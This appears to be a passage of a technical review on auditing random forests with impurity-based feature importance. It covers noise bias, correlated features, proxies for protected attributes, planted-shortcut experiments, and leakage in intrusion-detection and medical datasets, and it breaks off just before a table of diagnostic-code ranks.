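A group's total importance includes the credit each column gets for fitting noise, so eight unrelated noise columns that score 0.02 each total 0.16, more than a core feature that scores 0.10. It is fairer to compare the group's total with the total for shuffled copies of the same columns. Shuffling the group's rows together preserves the columns' correlations with one another but removes their relation to the label.

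The greater difficulty is defining the groups beforehand. Toloşi and Lengauer clustered the features by correlation, which works well for neighbouring genes. In a hospital table, the hospital code may correlate with age because one hospital treats older patients. With a low correlation cut-off, one group will contain both the shortcut and a core feature, and its score will not show which of them the forest uses. A high cut-off will leave some copies of the shortcut outside the group.

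Pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy among larger sets of features. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* notes that a feature can score low when different combinations of features allow the same prediction, and cites Efron's analysis of gene activity in prostate cancer. Genuer and colleagues ran their selection procedure five times on the same prostate data, which covered 102 samples and 6,033 genes. Each run chose between six and ten genes for prediction, and only five genes appeared in every set. A group built around one of these sets would omit genes that could replace its members.

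For each feature, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, find the group of columns that correlate with it among cases with the same label. They then train one forest without those columns and another that also lacks the feature itself. The difference in accuracy between the two forests is the feature's corrected importance.

Comparing only cases with the same label makes sense because any two good predictors otherwise look partly redundant. In the example, S and C have a correlation of 0.48 over all cases only because both follow the label. Within each class they are uncorrelated, so the method would not treat C as a copy of S. If the table holds eight exact copies of S, the method compares a forest that has C and one copy, which is right in 90 percent of cases, with a forest that has only C, which is right in 80 percent. Each copy therefore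 scores 10 percentage points, and the copies no longer dilute one another's scores.

Zhou and colleagues also tried dividing the columns into fixed clusters, which can separate correlated features. One of their datasets contains seven measurements of 210 wheat kernels. Groove length correlates with kernel length, area and perimeter, but the clustering grouped it only with kernel length. The separate groups raised the importance of groove length substantially, whereas the clusters left it unchanged. They attribute the difference to area and perimeter, which remained in the comparison forest and partly masked the importance of groove length.

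The evidence that the corrected scores are more accurate is weak. Zhou and colleagues tested seven public datasets and judged the scores by whether they agreed with knowledge of the subject. In the heart disease data, for example, the scores for age and gender rose from almost zero, which they consider sensible because both matter medically. But a feature can matter medically without having much influence on a particular forest. The method replaces permutation importance, not MDI, and trains new forests for each feature, so a copy of S that the original forest never used would also score 10 points. The corrected score therefore helps find columns that could serve as a shortcut, but not determine which of them an existing forest uses.

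### Proxies for a removed attribute

When an employer deletes a protected attribute, such as gender, before training a model, the attribute's importance drops to zero, but proxies can still reveal it. The names of all-women colleges did this in Amazon's hiring tool. Suppose past hiring decisions agree with gender in 80 percent of cases, and another yes/no column agrees with gender in 90 percent but has no other relation to the decisions. A tree that considers both columns splits on gender, which gets an importance of 0.180, while the proxy gets zero. If the employer deletes gender, the tree splits on the proxy instead, which agrees with the decisions in 74 percent of cases ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$) and gets an importance of 0.115.

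Several weak proxies can replace the attribute almost completely. Three such columns with independent errors have a total score of 0.162, or 90 percent of gender's score. But that total is split among them, so each column averages only 0.054 and is easy to miss, as copies of a shortcut are. The same can happen when an analyst deletes a hospital code but leaves the ward, the scanner type and the postcode in the table.

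Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter way to look for proxies in 2017, in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*. Their definition of proxy use applies to parts of a program, such as a test or a subtree in a decision tree. A part counts as a proxy in use only if its output is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the program's final output. If $U$ is the part's output and $A$ is the attribute, the association is

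$$\frac{I(U;A)}{H(U,A)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the joint entropy. The ratio is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, Datta and colleagues replace the part's output for one person with its output for another person chosen at random:

$$\Pr\big[f(X,U) \ne f(X,U')\big]$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the program, $X$ is the person's data, and $U'$ is the output for the other person. The program has proxy use if at least one part exceeds a chosen threshold on both association and influence. For a tree that decides with a single split on the 90 percent proxy, the association is $0.531/1.469 = 0.36$ and the influence is 0.5, because two random people have different proxy values half the time.

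A ranked list of MDI scores doesn't show how much a column influences the decision or how strongly it is associated with an attribute that is no longer in the table. In the tree that splits on C before S, C gets 51 percent of the credit, but it affects only the predicted probability, not the predicted class. If C were a proxy for gender, it would be at the top of the list even though it had no influence on the decision.

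Examining parts of the tree can also reveal proxies formed by a combination of columns. Suppose two yes/no columns are each independent of the protected attribute, but match exactly when a person belongs to the protected group. Checking each column separately would find nothing, but a subtree that splits on both can reproduce the attribute perfectly, with an association of 1. A ranked list would show the two columns as separate bars, without indicating that together they encode the attribute.

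Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a detected use is acceptable, since a hospital may have good reasons for inferring a pregnancy when an advertiser does not. If the use is unacceptable, their repair procedure replaces that part of the model with a constant. The auditor must choose both thresholds and needs the protected attribute for a sample of cases, even if the model never receives it. Forests are harder to check than single trees because changing the output of one subtree in a forest of 500 trees rarely changes the majority vote. Hundreds of subtrees may therefore each fall below the influence threshold even though together they decide the outcome.

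## What a score can show about a shortcut

Even after an auditor corrects the scores for noise and adds up those of correlated columns, a ranked list shows only which columns a forest used to fit its training data. Some of these columns may be shortcuts, but to identify them the auditor has to know something about where the model will be used, and the list doesn't contain that information.

### One model in two places

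The tree from the earlier example splits first on the shortcut feature S, and its predicted class always equals S. In its training data, S agrees with the label in 90 percent of cases, and the core feature C agrees in 80 percent. Suppose hospitals in two regions install this tree. In the first region, S has the same relation to the label as in the training data. In the second, S is unrelated to the label, and half of the patients are ill.

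| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| MDI of S | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Accuracy of the tree | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a prediction from C alone | 80% | 80% |

Feature S is the better predictor in the first region and has no predictive value in the second. Its mean decrease in impurity (MDI) is the same in both because MDI depends only on the tree and its training cases, which are the same wherever the tree is used. Any MDI cut-off that flags S as a shortcut in the second region would also flag it in the first, where relying on S does no harm.

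The same argument applies to gain importance, the corrected scores, Shapley values, and permutation importance on test cases from the original source. Even a perfect measure of reliance would give the same result for both regions, since the tree's predictions depend entirely on S in both. Any such score, including MDI, therefore has to be combined with outside knowledge, and the argument is no reason to prefer another score to MDI.

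Often this knowledge is an expert's judgement. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hand X-ray with a hospital tag that has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. They hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, describes how researchers combine explanation tools with domain knowledge to make this decision. Labelled cases from the second region would be stronger evidence, because the auditor could check directly whether S still predicts the label there.

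Sometimes the auditor knows an invariance, a change to the input that cannot change the correct answer. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scale of their optimisation problems, which could not affect two search algorithms that use only the ranking of solutions. The stretching altered 23 of the 59 features, and random forests and XGBoost models failed in the same way as the neural network in the main experiment. For another pair of algorithms, which search using the values, stretching also changed the correct answers. The researchers had to know how the algorithms work to tell that the values were a shortcut for the first pair but relevant to the second.

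### The score as a screening test

Auditors bring outside knowledge to a list of features. An auditor who finds the hospital code in third place will recognise the problem, even though its score looks like any other number. The column only has to rank high enough for the auditor to notice it. MDI then works as a screening test that takes little computation and selects columns for closer examination. Foote and Krizanc recommend a similar order, in which users first assess the importance scores that are quick to compute and turn to more computationally demanding methods only if necessary.

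A screening test can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a model with 100 columns relies on three shortcuts, and two of them are among the ten highest scores. An auditor who checks only those ten examines eight harmless columns and misses one shortcut, but ten columns picked at random would contain only 0.3 shortcuts on average. Examining a harmless column takes an expert a few minutes, while a missed shortcut may cause errors for years, so it makes sense to check well beyond the top ten.

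The main errors of the screen have different causes, and some are easier to reduce than others.

| Error | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A noise column with many values | Scores from out-of-bag cases or shuffled copies |
| False alarm | A column that gets credit but hardly affects predictions | A test of reliance |
| Miss | A rare yes/no flag | Comparison with flags of similar frequency |
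| Miss | Several columns that carry the same signal | Adding up the scores of the group |
| Miss | An effect that depends on another column | Averaging over many trees, in part |
| Miss | A shortcut inside a legitimate column | Splitting the score by threshold |

Core features will also rank near the top in any good model, but an expert can usually rule them out as shortcuts quickly. Redundant columns cause more trouble because they push other features down the list. In simulations for *FACT* (2022), a paper on statistical tests for random forests, one feature had no effect of its own but correlated with a strong feature. In two of three settings, it frequently had a higher MDI than another feature that did affect the outcome. If the lower-ranked feature were a shortcut, an auditor who checked only the top few features would miss it.

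Some researchers screen columns before training. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) describes a leakage score that measures how well a simple lookup table predicts the label from one column. For each value $v$ of the column, the table predicts the most common label. If $L$ is the share of cases that it gets right and $p_{\text{maj}}$ is the share of the most common label, the adjusted score is

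$$L^* = \frac{L-p_{\text{maj}}}{1-p_{\text{maj}}}$$

S is right in 90 percent of cases and half of the labels are positive, so its score is $(0.9-0.5)/0.5 = 0.8$. C scores 0.6. The researchers used the score to find identifier-like columns, which it does very well, but a record number unique to each patient scores a perfect 1 even if it is noise. The calculation doesn't involve a model, so the score shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones a forest uses.

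*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, instead screens features by the model's errors. It looks at cases that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it. If the model relies on the cue, it will predict the cue's associated label more often in these cases than in cases with the same true label but no cue. In the example, the tree predicts a positive label for all five negative cases with S equal to 1 and for none of the other 45. For C, it predicts a positive label for one of the ten negative cases with C and four of the 40 without it, which is 10 percent of each group. The comparison correctly shows that the predicted class depends on S and not on C, whichever feature the tree splits on first.

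An auditor would need out-of-bag votes to use this screen on a fully grown forest, because the forest has memorised most of its training labels and makes too few errors on them. The screen also flags core features, such as oxygen saturation in the first example, where the tree predicts pneumonia for all eight healthy patients with low saturation. An expert therefore still has to judge whether a model should rely on the flagged feature.

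### A needed column with a score of zero

A score of zero does not rule out a feature as a shortcut. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) treats the definition of irrelevance that matters for reliance as functional, meaning that a feature is irrelevant to a model if the other features alone determine every prediction. Other definitions depend on whether the feature is associated with the label, adds information to the other features, lowers the best achievable error, or causes the outcome. The paper concludes that MDI does not target any one of these definitions, because greedy splitting mixes several kinds of association with details of the algorithm.

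The standard example of a needed feature with a zero score is the exclusive or (xor). Suppose A and B are independent binary features, each 1 in half of the cases, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is 1. The root has a Gini index of 0.5. If the tree splits on A first, half of the cases on each side are still positive, so A scores 0. The splits on B then make all four leaves pure, so B scores the full 0.5. But A is just as necessary as B, because changing either feature reverses every prediction.

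Bias correction doesn't help, since A's score is too low. The split on A leaves the predicted value at 0.5 on both sides, so A's MDI-oob is also zero. A split count is more informative here, because the model cannot depend directly on a column that no tree splits on, whereas a column with zero MDI may still affect every prediction.

A shortcut can have an importance score near zero when hospitals have different routines. Suppose one hospital scans its sickest patients at the bedside, while another uses bedside scans for routine checks and sends suspected pneumonia cases to the radiology department. A bedside scan then suggests pneumonia at the first hospital and its absence at the second. If a tree splits on the hospital code first, the code may score almost zero and the bedside scan may receive nearly all the importance. An auditor could accept the bedside scan as a sensible sign of severe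 illness and never learn that its effect on the prediction depends on the hospital.

Averaging over many trees partly solves the problem. If half the trees start with A and half with B, each feature gets 0.25. Louppe and colleagues' formula gives the same equal division.

The credit is no longer divided equally if one feature is unbalanced. Suppose B is 1 in 84 percent of cases. The label is usually the opposite of A, so A alone predicts it fairly well, while B alone still predicts nothing. A tree that splits on A first credits 0.231 to A and 0.269 to B, and a tree that splits on B first credits all 0.5 to A. Averaged over the two trees, A gets 73 percent of the total and B gets 27 percent, although changing either feature still reverses every prediction.

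Results from Ayad and colleagues fit this calculation. They simulated xor data with 1,000 cases and two independent, normally distributed features with means of 0 and 1. A single tree gave the features 44 and 56 percent of the importance, and a forest gave them 69 and 31 percent. If the xor rule depends on whether each feature is above zero, the feature with mean 1 meets the condition in 84 percent of cases, and the calculation predicts 46 and 54 percent for the tree and 73 and 27 percent for the forest.

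Ayad and colleagues treat 50 percent for each feature as the correct answer because both are necessary. By that standard, averaging over trees made the scores worse. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the forest used trees of at most two levels and classified only 85 percent of cases correctly, while the single tree made no errors. But better learning would not fix the calculated 73 to 27 split, because that calculation already assumes that every tree learns the rule perfectly.

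In a table with many columns, the forest may not pick up the interaction between A and B until deep in its trees. At the root, splitting on A or B reduces impurity no more than splitting on a binary noise feature, and binary noise features rarely win a split against continuous ones. The tree therefore usually splits on noise first and reaches A and B only in smaller nodes. If each split must reduce impurity by a minimum amount, the tree may stop growing before it splits on either.

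### A shortcut inside a legitimate column

An expert can rule out a column as a shortcut only if all the information in it is legitimate. Laboratory results often combine the measured value with whether a doctor ordered the test. Suppose a table records the level of a protein that rises with inflammation and enters −1 when nobody ordered the test. Of the 100 patients, 50 had the test and 35 of them have pneumonia, compared with 5 of the other 50. A split between −1 and the lowest real value lowers the Gini index from 0.48 to 0.30, so the column gets a score of 0.180 for separating patients a doctor was already worried about from the rest.

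The measured values add much less. Suppose 25 of the 30 tested patients with high values are ill, as are 10 of the 20 with low values. Separating these two groups adds 0.027 to the test's importance, for a total of 0.207. The chart shows one bar for the laboratory test, but 87 percent of its length comes from the decision to order the test. If a new hospital tests every patient on admission, nobody will have the value −1, and the tree will give every patient at least a 50 percent probability of pneumonia.

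Held-out cases from the same hospital have the same ordering pattern, so MDI-oob would not reveal this. But if the software stores the threshold of every split, an auditor can divide the column's score into credit for the cut next to −1 and credit for all other cuts. This works only if the auditor suspects that the missing values matter. If the hospital had replaced them with the average value, a tree would need two cuts to isolate them, and the credit would be harder to separate.

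Tanaka and colleagues found signs of such mixed columns in their optimisation features. They added stretched copies of the training problems, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from information that stretching destroys. The $R^2$ on stretched test problems rose to 0.58, while a model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter reached 0.45, so the 23 other columns seem to contain valid information too. Deleting those columns would remove that information along with the shortcut, whereas adding the stretched copies seems to have reduced reliance on the shortcut alone. The researchers used a neural network and did not test any importance scores.

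Data preparation can also introduce leakage into an ordinary column. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage on eight datasets with three model families, including random forests. One is global target encoding, which replaces each category with the average label of its cases, calculated before the test cases are set aside. When the categories were uninformative, the apparent gain in performance grew as the number of cases per category fell.

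The effect on MDI follows from the variance of an average. If each category has $m$ cases and no relation to the label, encoding categories by their average label lets a tree remove about $1/m$ of the root's impurity. With balanced labels, Gini impurity falls by about 0.05 for ten cases per category and 0.25 for two. Out-of-bag scoring doesn't correct this, since each out-of-bag patient's own label went into the average. The high score is a correct warning, but if the column is just named "ward", an auditor has little reason to suspect the encoding.

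Some leaks do not come from any single feature. In the same benchmark, duplicate cases shared between the training and test data distorted the evaluation of random forests more than that of the other models. A forest can identify a duplicated patient from any sufficiently detailed combination of features, so no single feature need have an importance score that stands out.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

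To measure how often a screen misses shortcuts, researchers can plant a shortcut in the data, confirm that a model relies on it, and check whether the score reveals it. Searches found no experiment that does this with impurity scores on tabular data. The most relevant planted-shortcut experiments use neural networks and other explanation methods, so they are only indirect evidence about impurity scores.

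Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the mark to unmarked images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured the share that the model reassigned to the marked class. They classed a model as shortcut-reliant if this share was above 85 percent and as normal if it was below 10 percent. They therefore knew which models relied on the shortcut before they looked at any explanation.

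One study tested heatmaps that highlight influential parts of an image, concept scores that measure the influence of user-defined features, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps and concept scores could reveal a visible mark, such as a hospital tag, when the user knew what to look for, but they worked poorly on blur. When the user did not know about the mark and looked only at ordinary images, none of the methods reliably exposed it. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag in models that ignored it.

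Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw no explanations gave the shortcut-reliant model a median rating of 4. Those who saw explanations but knew nothing about possible shortcuts gave it a median of 3, which the researchers did not count as a clear rejection. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2.

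Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that Adebayo and colleagues had compared explanations by how similar two heatmaps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which always highlighted what the model used, and uninformative random ones. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the random ones 0.965, so a high similarity was little evidence that a method worked.

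They replaced this measure with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. For each planted mark, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested on explanations from the remaining 60 models. With heatmaps, it was 72 to 83 percent accurate on one dataset and 99 to 100 percent accurate on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It often succeeded even with images that contained neither the mark nor the class associated with it, where a person could see nothing unusual.

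The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues showed that explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts, but they trained their classifier on 140 models with known answers, and half of those models relied on the mark in question. An auditor with one model and no such examples is in a position more like that of the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

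Auditing a table is easier than auditing images in one respect. A heatmap describes one image, so people who look only at images without the tag cannot discover it. MDI covers all training cases and lists every column by name, so an auditor can recognise a shortcut without having to think of it beforehand. A signal spread over many columns or hidden inside a laboratory test is more like the blurred background than the tag, and the blurred background was the mark that explanations handled worst. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it on tree ensembles.

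A test of MDI could report its results the way *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) does. The researchers planted five misleading correlations in audio data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The detection method clearly described three of the four. For the other, it pointed to a continuous sound when the planted one was wind. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. Five correlations are too few for a precise error rate, but reporting results this way separates the shortcuts the models used from those that were only available.

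The closest experiments on forests use ordinary effects of known size. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 cases with 20 independent features whose coefficients increased in equal steps. With all the data, the forest's Gini importance ranked the features correctly. With only ten cases, the scores of neighbouring features overlapped. When the researchers instead removed half of the features, the remaining ones stayed in order, even though the forest's AUC was 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.68 it reached with ten cases.

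This suggests that a weak model trained on many cases can still rank features meaningfully when screening for shortcuts. The evidence from real data is less clear. Across six medical datasets, the difference between removing cases and removing features was significant in only two, and in opposite directions. The simulated features were also independent and all of the same type, which avoids the problems that make shortcuts hard to find.

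Researchers could adapt Adebayo and colleagues' check for reliance to test MDI directly on tabular data. They would plant a flag, take the cases that a forest predicts to be negative, set the flag to 1, and count how many predictions change. In the example with S and C, all the predictions change for S and none change for C with either order of splits, whereas their MDI shares depend on the order. Using many forests that rely on the flag to different degrees, the researchers could measure how often MDI ranks it among the top ten columns. They could repeat the test with the same signal spread over eight copies, dependent on a second column, or hidden in the missing values of a laboratory test.

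## Audits in network security, medicine and language-model monitoring

Researchers regularly publish impurity scores for models of network traffic, patient records and other real data. Their papers show how people interpret the scores in practice and whether anyone checks that the model relies on the top-ranked columns.

### Port numbers in intrusion detection

Intrusion detection models usually classify flows. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two computers, including its duration, the number of packets and bytes, and two port numbers. The destination port usually shows which service the sender contacted, such as web pages or remote login. The source port is typically a temporary number that the sender's operating system picks.

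In *Tree-based Intelligent Intrusion Detection System in Internet of Vehicles*, Yang, Moubayed and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of tree model, including a random forest and XGBoost, on CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of normal traffic and attacks. For each type of attack, they averaged the four models' importance scores. The destination port was among the top three features for five of the six types.

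| Attack | Rank of the destination port | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (password guessing) | 1 | 0.373 |
| Botnet | 1 | 0.236 |
| Infiltration | 3 | 0.115 |
| Denial of service | 3 | 0.079 |
| Web attack | 3 | 0.062 |

Yang and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the port reflects the attacks, and suggested that network supervisors monitor the top-ranked features. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker has to contact a login service to guess passwords. But the port only shows which service was contacted, and legitimate users contact it too. If the normal users in a dataset rarely log in remotely, the port alone is almost enough to identify the attack. In a network where remote logins are routine, a rule based on the port would flag every administrator who logs in that way.

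The researchers retrained their models on only the highest-ranked features, keeping enough for the scores to add up to 0.9. This left 36 of 78 features, and XGBoost's accuracy fell only from 99.78 to 99.70 percent. The model can therefore do without the lowest-scoring features, but the test doesn't show whether it needs the port, or whether the port would still predict attacks elsewhere.

In *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2025), Hossan, Rubel and colleagues interpreted a newer benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in much the same way. In their random forest, flow duration had an MDI of about 0.28, packet length 0.24 and destination port 0.18. They attributed the port's score to attacks that target particular services, but did not remove or change the port in any of their nine reported analyses.

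Hossan and colleagues' scores are also hard to interpret for reasons that have nothing to do with attacks. The trees grew until their leaves were pure, and Scornet advises against ever interpreting MDI from such trees. Cardinality also favours the port, which can take thousands of values, over the protocol column, which has only three in this dataset and scored 0.12. The scores describe the random forest, but Hossan and colleagues recommend a neural network. They report an AUC of 1.00 and acknowledge that leakage between the training and test data could be one reason for it.

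A port number can predict attacks simply because of how the data was collected. *ENCODE* (Cao, Blaise and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic. The dataset's creators ran the malware on virtual machines with Windows XP, which by default picks source ports between 1025 and 5000. Many of the malicious flows have source ports below 6000, most commonly 2077, 1025 and 2079, while the benign flows have a clearly different distribution. A model that uses the source port can therefore score well by recognising the virtual machines, without learning anything about malware.

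Cao and colleagues found this by plotting the ports and knowing how the operating system assigns them, without using importance scores. MDI would probably rank the source port high, because one threshold near 5000 separates many malicious flows from benign ones. But a column with thousands of values can also rank high because trees can use it to fit noise, so they could not have identified the virtual machines from the score alone.

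Cao and colleagues left both ports out of their models, although their evidence concerns only the source port. The attacker chooses the destination port, so the finding does not prove that Yang and Hossan and their colleagues misread their scores. But their readings lack a similar check of how the dataset's creators produced the attacks and whether normal traffic used the same ports. Cao and colleagues did not measure how much a model gains from the source port, so their evidence shows that a shortcut is present but not that any particular model uses it.

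An importance list can also look harmless even when the model fails elsewhere. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. It classified 99.79 percent of test cases correctly. The most important features were the number of bytes and packets from the source, followed by several fields about domain-name lookups, and an expert would have little reason to object to any of them.

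When the researchers trained a forest on TON_IoT and tested it on another dataset, UNSW-NB15, its accuracy was 39.54 percent. When they trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, accuracy was 38.07 percent. Packet counts are distributed differently in the two datasets, so a threshold that separates attacks from normal traffic in one may fail in the other. In that case, traffic volume would be a shortcut even though it describes how the traffic behaves.

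However, the researchers ranked the features of a different forest from the one that failed. The cross-dataset tests used only the seven features that the two datasets share. The researchers don't report how well a forest with these seven features does within one dataset, so part of the drop could come from the missing features. Logistic regression had a higher accuracy, 77.79 percent, when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, but its precision and recall imply that it labelled almost every flow an attack, and about 78 percent of the flows in TON_IoT are attacks.

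### Removing addresses and adding timestamps

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested suspected shortcuts by retraining models with different sets of columns. Their dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, has 3.6 million flows, about a fifth of them attacks, and two obvious shortcuts. One is the attacker's address, because 99.5 percent of the attack flows came from a single machine, excluding man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly relays other devices' traffic. The other is time, because the dataset's creators recorded each type of attack in its own period.

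Roy and Minu trained LightGBM, a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on four sets of columns. The full set has 55 columns on traffic behaviour, such as volumes and timing, 12 on applications and protocols, two for ports and six for host identifiers, but no timestamps. The table shows macro-F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign traffic. F1 combines precision and recall.

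| Columns | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set (75) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 89.86 ± 6.42 |
| Without host identifiers (69) | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 89.33 ± 6.45 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.28 ± 0.42 | 97.37 ± 1.17 | 84.07 ± 13.03 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

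Removing the host identifiers barely changed the results, even though almost all of these attacks came from one address. A strong association in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will lose without the column. The 99.5 percent figure is the share of attacks that came from the address, but the address's usefulness to a model depends on the share of its flows that were attacks. The behaviour columns identify most attacks on their own, so they could replace the address, and the small drop does not show that the original LightGBM model ignored it. That model may have relied heavily on the address, while the retrained model found a substitute.

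The differences between the first three rows are uncertain because they are all smaller than the standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. In each run, Roy and Minu randomly assigned whole recordings to training or testing. Three quite different models have the same standard deviation of 8.18 on the behaviour columns, which suggests that most of the variation comes from which recordings ended up in the test set. Comparing two sets of columns on the same split would remove much of this variation, but Roy and Minu report only averages over the three runs. The apparent gain of about four points from also removing ports and application fields is suggestive at best.

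The evidence on timestamps is stronger, especially for man-in-the-middle attacks. LightGBM detected 35.66 percent of them from behaviour alone and 99.50 percent with timestamps, with standard deviations below 0.4 points. Such a large improvement almost certainly comes from the added columns, so this comparison shows that the trained model relies on them. The random forest improved less, to 47.59 percent, and the linear model did not improve at all.

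Roy and Minu attribute the difference between trees and the linear model to how each can use time. A tree can isolate a recording period with two thresholds, one at each end, and then use behaviour to separate attacks from benign traffic within it. A linear model's prediction can only rise or fall steadily with time, which doesn't help when attacks and benign traffic occur in scattered periods.

Holding out whole recordings did not expose this shortcut, because the test recordings of each attack came from the same period as the training recordings. After deployment, every new flow would have a later timestamp than any in the training data. Each split on timestamp would then send it the same way as the latest training flows, which come from the period of the last recorded attack.

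Roy and Minu also ran LightGBM with individual flows split at random, so that flows from one recording could appear in both training and test data. With the full set of columns, the random split raised the share of attacks detected from 80.60 to 93.49 percent, but macro-F1, a measure of overall performance, fell slightly from 88.36 to 87.99. With the behaviour columns, the share of alarms that were real attacks fell from 86.78 to 73.44 percent.

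Roy and Minu's evidence does not establish their claim that the models had memorised the attacker's address. The claim rests on DNS beaconing, in which an infected computer contacts its controller through what look like ordinary domain-name lookups. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78 percent of these flows with the full set of columns and none with behaviour columns alone. But the comparison removed the ports and the application fields as well as the address, and any of these columns could have made the difference.

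The models trained without host identifiers could show whether the address was necessary for detecting beacons, depending on whether they still detected about 28 percent of them or none. Roy and Minu trained these models but report beacon detection only for the linear one, which found no beacons with any set of columns.

The study contains no impurity scores, so it can't show whether MDI or gain would have exposed the timestamps. LightGBM and the random forest calculate these scores during training. Publishing them would have let an auditor check whether the timestamps ranked near the top, and whether the address did too, even though removing it had almost no effect.

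### Trees that imitate other models

Many network classifiers are neural networks, which have no splits to score. According to *Bias in the Shadows*, a 2022 method called Trustee looks for shortcuts by turning such a black-box model into an interpretable one. Methods of this kind generally run the black-box model on many cases and train a tree to reproduce its predictions. An expert can then check the tree for splits on suspicious columns.

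The same idea can correct a weakness of MDI, as the example with S and C shows. In the tree that splits on C first, C gets 51 percent of the credit, although the predicted class always equals S. If an auditor trains a second tree on the first tree's predicted classes instead of the true labels, and lets the root consider both features, one split on S makes both leaves pure and S gets all of the credit. The second tree's importance scores therefore reflect which features determine the first tree's predictions, to the extent that the second tree reproduces them.

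A copy can still split on the wrong column. If the table contains two identical columns, the original model may use one while the copy splits on the other, and their predictions will agree on every case in the data. *Bias in the Shadows* criticizes methods like Trustee more broadly, because their results depend on the particular classifier and explanation tool and because the interpretable model is often no easier to understand than the original.

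The paper's alternative, BiasSeeker, does not use a classifier to find suspicious columns. It ranks the fields of network packets by adjusted mutual information, which is the information that a field $X$ carries about the label $Y$ after subtracting the amount expected by chance:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random reorderings of the values, much as the corrected forms of MDI subtract the score of a shuffled copy. A record number unique to each patient scores exactly zero, because it identifies every label equally well in any order. The leakage score from the cryptojacking study would give the same column the maximum score of 1.

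An expert then decides which of the highest-ranked fields have no meaningful connection to the label. For fields with absolute values, such as timestamps, BiasSeeker also calculates how much the score drops when relative values replace them. A large drop suggests that the field was useful because it identified a particular computer or session.

*Bias in the Shadows* argues that the ranking will find any feature a model exploits as a shortcut, because such a feature must carry information about the label. But the ranking misses features that predict the label only in combination. In the exclusive-or example, A and B each score zero, although together they determine the label. The ranking is also computed without a model, so it shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones a model uses.

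### Predictors recorded too late in medicine

In medicine, high importance scores have sometimes led readers to suspect leakage. Ye and colleagues (2018) used XGBoost and health records from Maine to predict who would develop high blood pressure, in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues (2021) objected in a published comment, *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, that the leading predictors included drugs for high blood pressure.

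A patient who takes such a drug may already have the condition, even if nobody has recorded the diagnosis. The model would then be detecting existing cases instead of predicting new ones. An importance list is useful here because anyone who knows what the drugs are for can spot the problem. But some of these drugs also treat heart failure, and for those patients a prescription could be a legitimate sign of risk. Measuring how much of the model's performance came from leakage would require checking why patients were taking the drugs, or at least retraining the model without them.

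Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, studied a more systematic form of leakage. Hospitals assign diagnostic codes for billing and finalise them only after the patient has left or died. The researchers used these codes alone to predict which of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital ended in death. About 2.0 percent did. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, a random forest 0.971 and XGBoost 0.973. Published models that used many other kinds of data from the same hospital did worse.

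They then ranked the codes by odds ratio in the logistic regression, by MDI in the random forest and by gain in XGBoost. The table gives the ranks of five codes.
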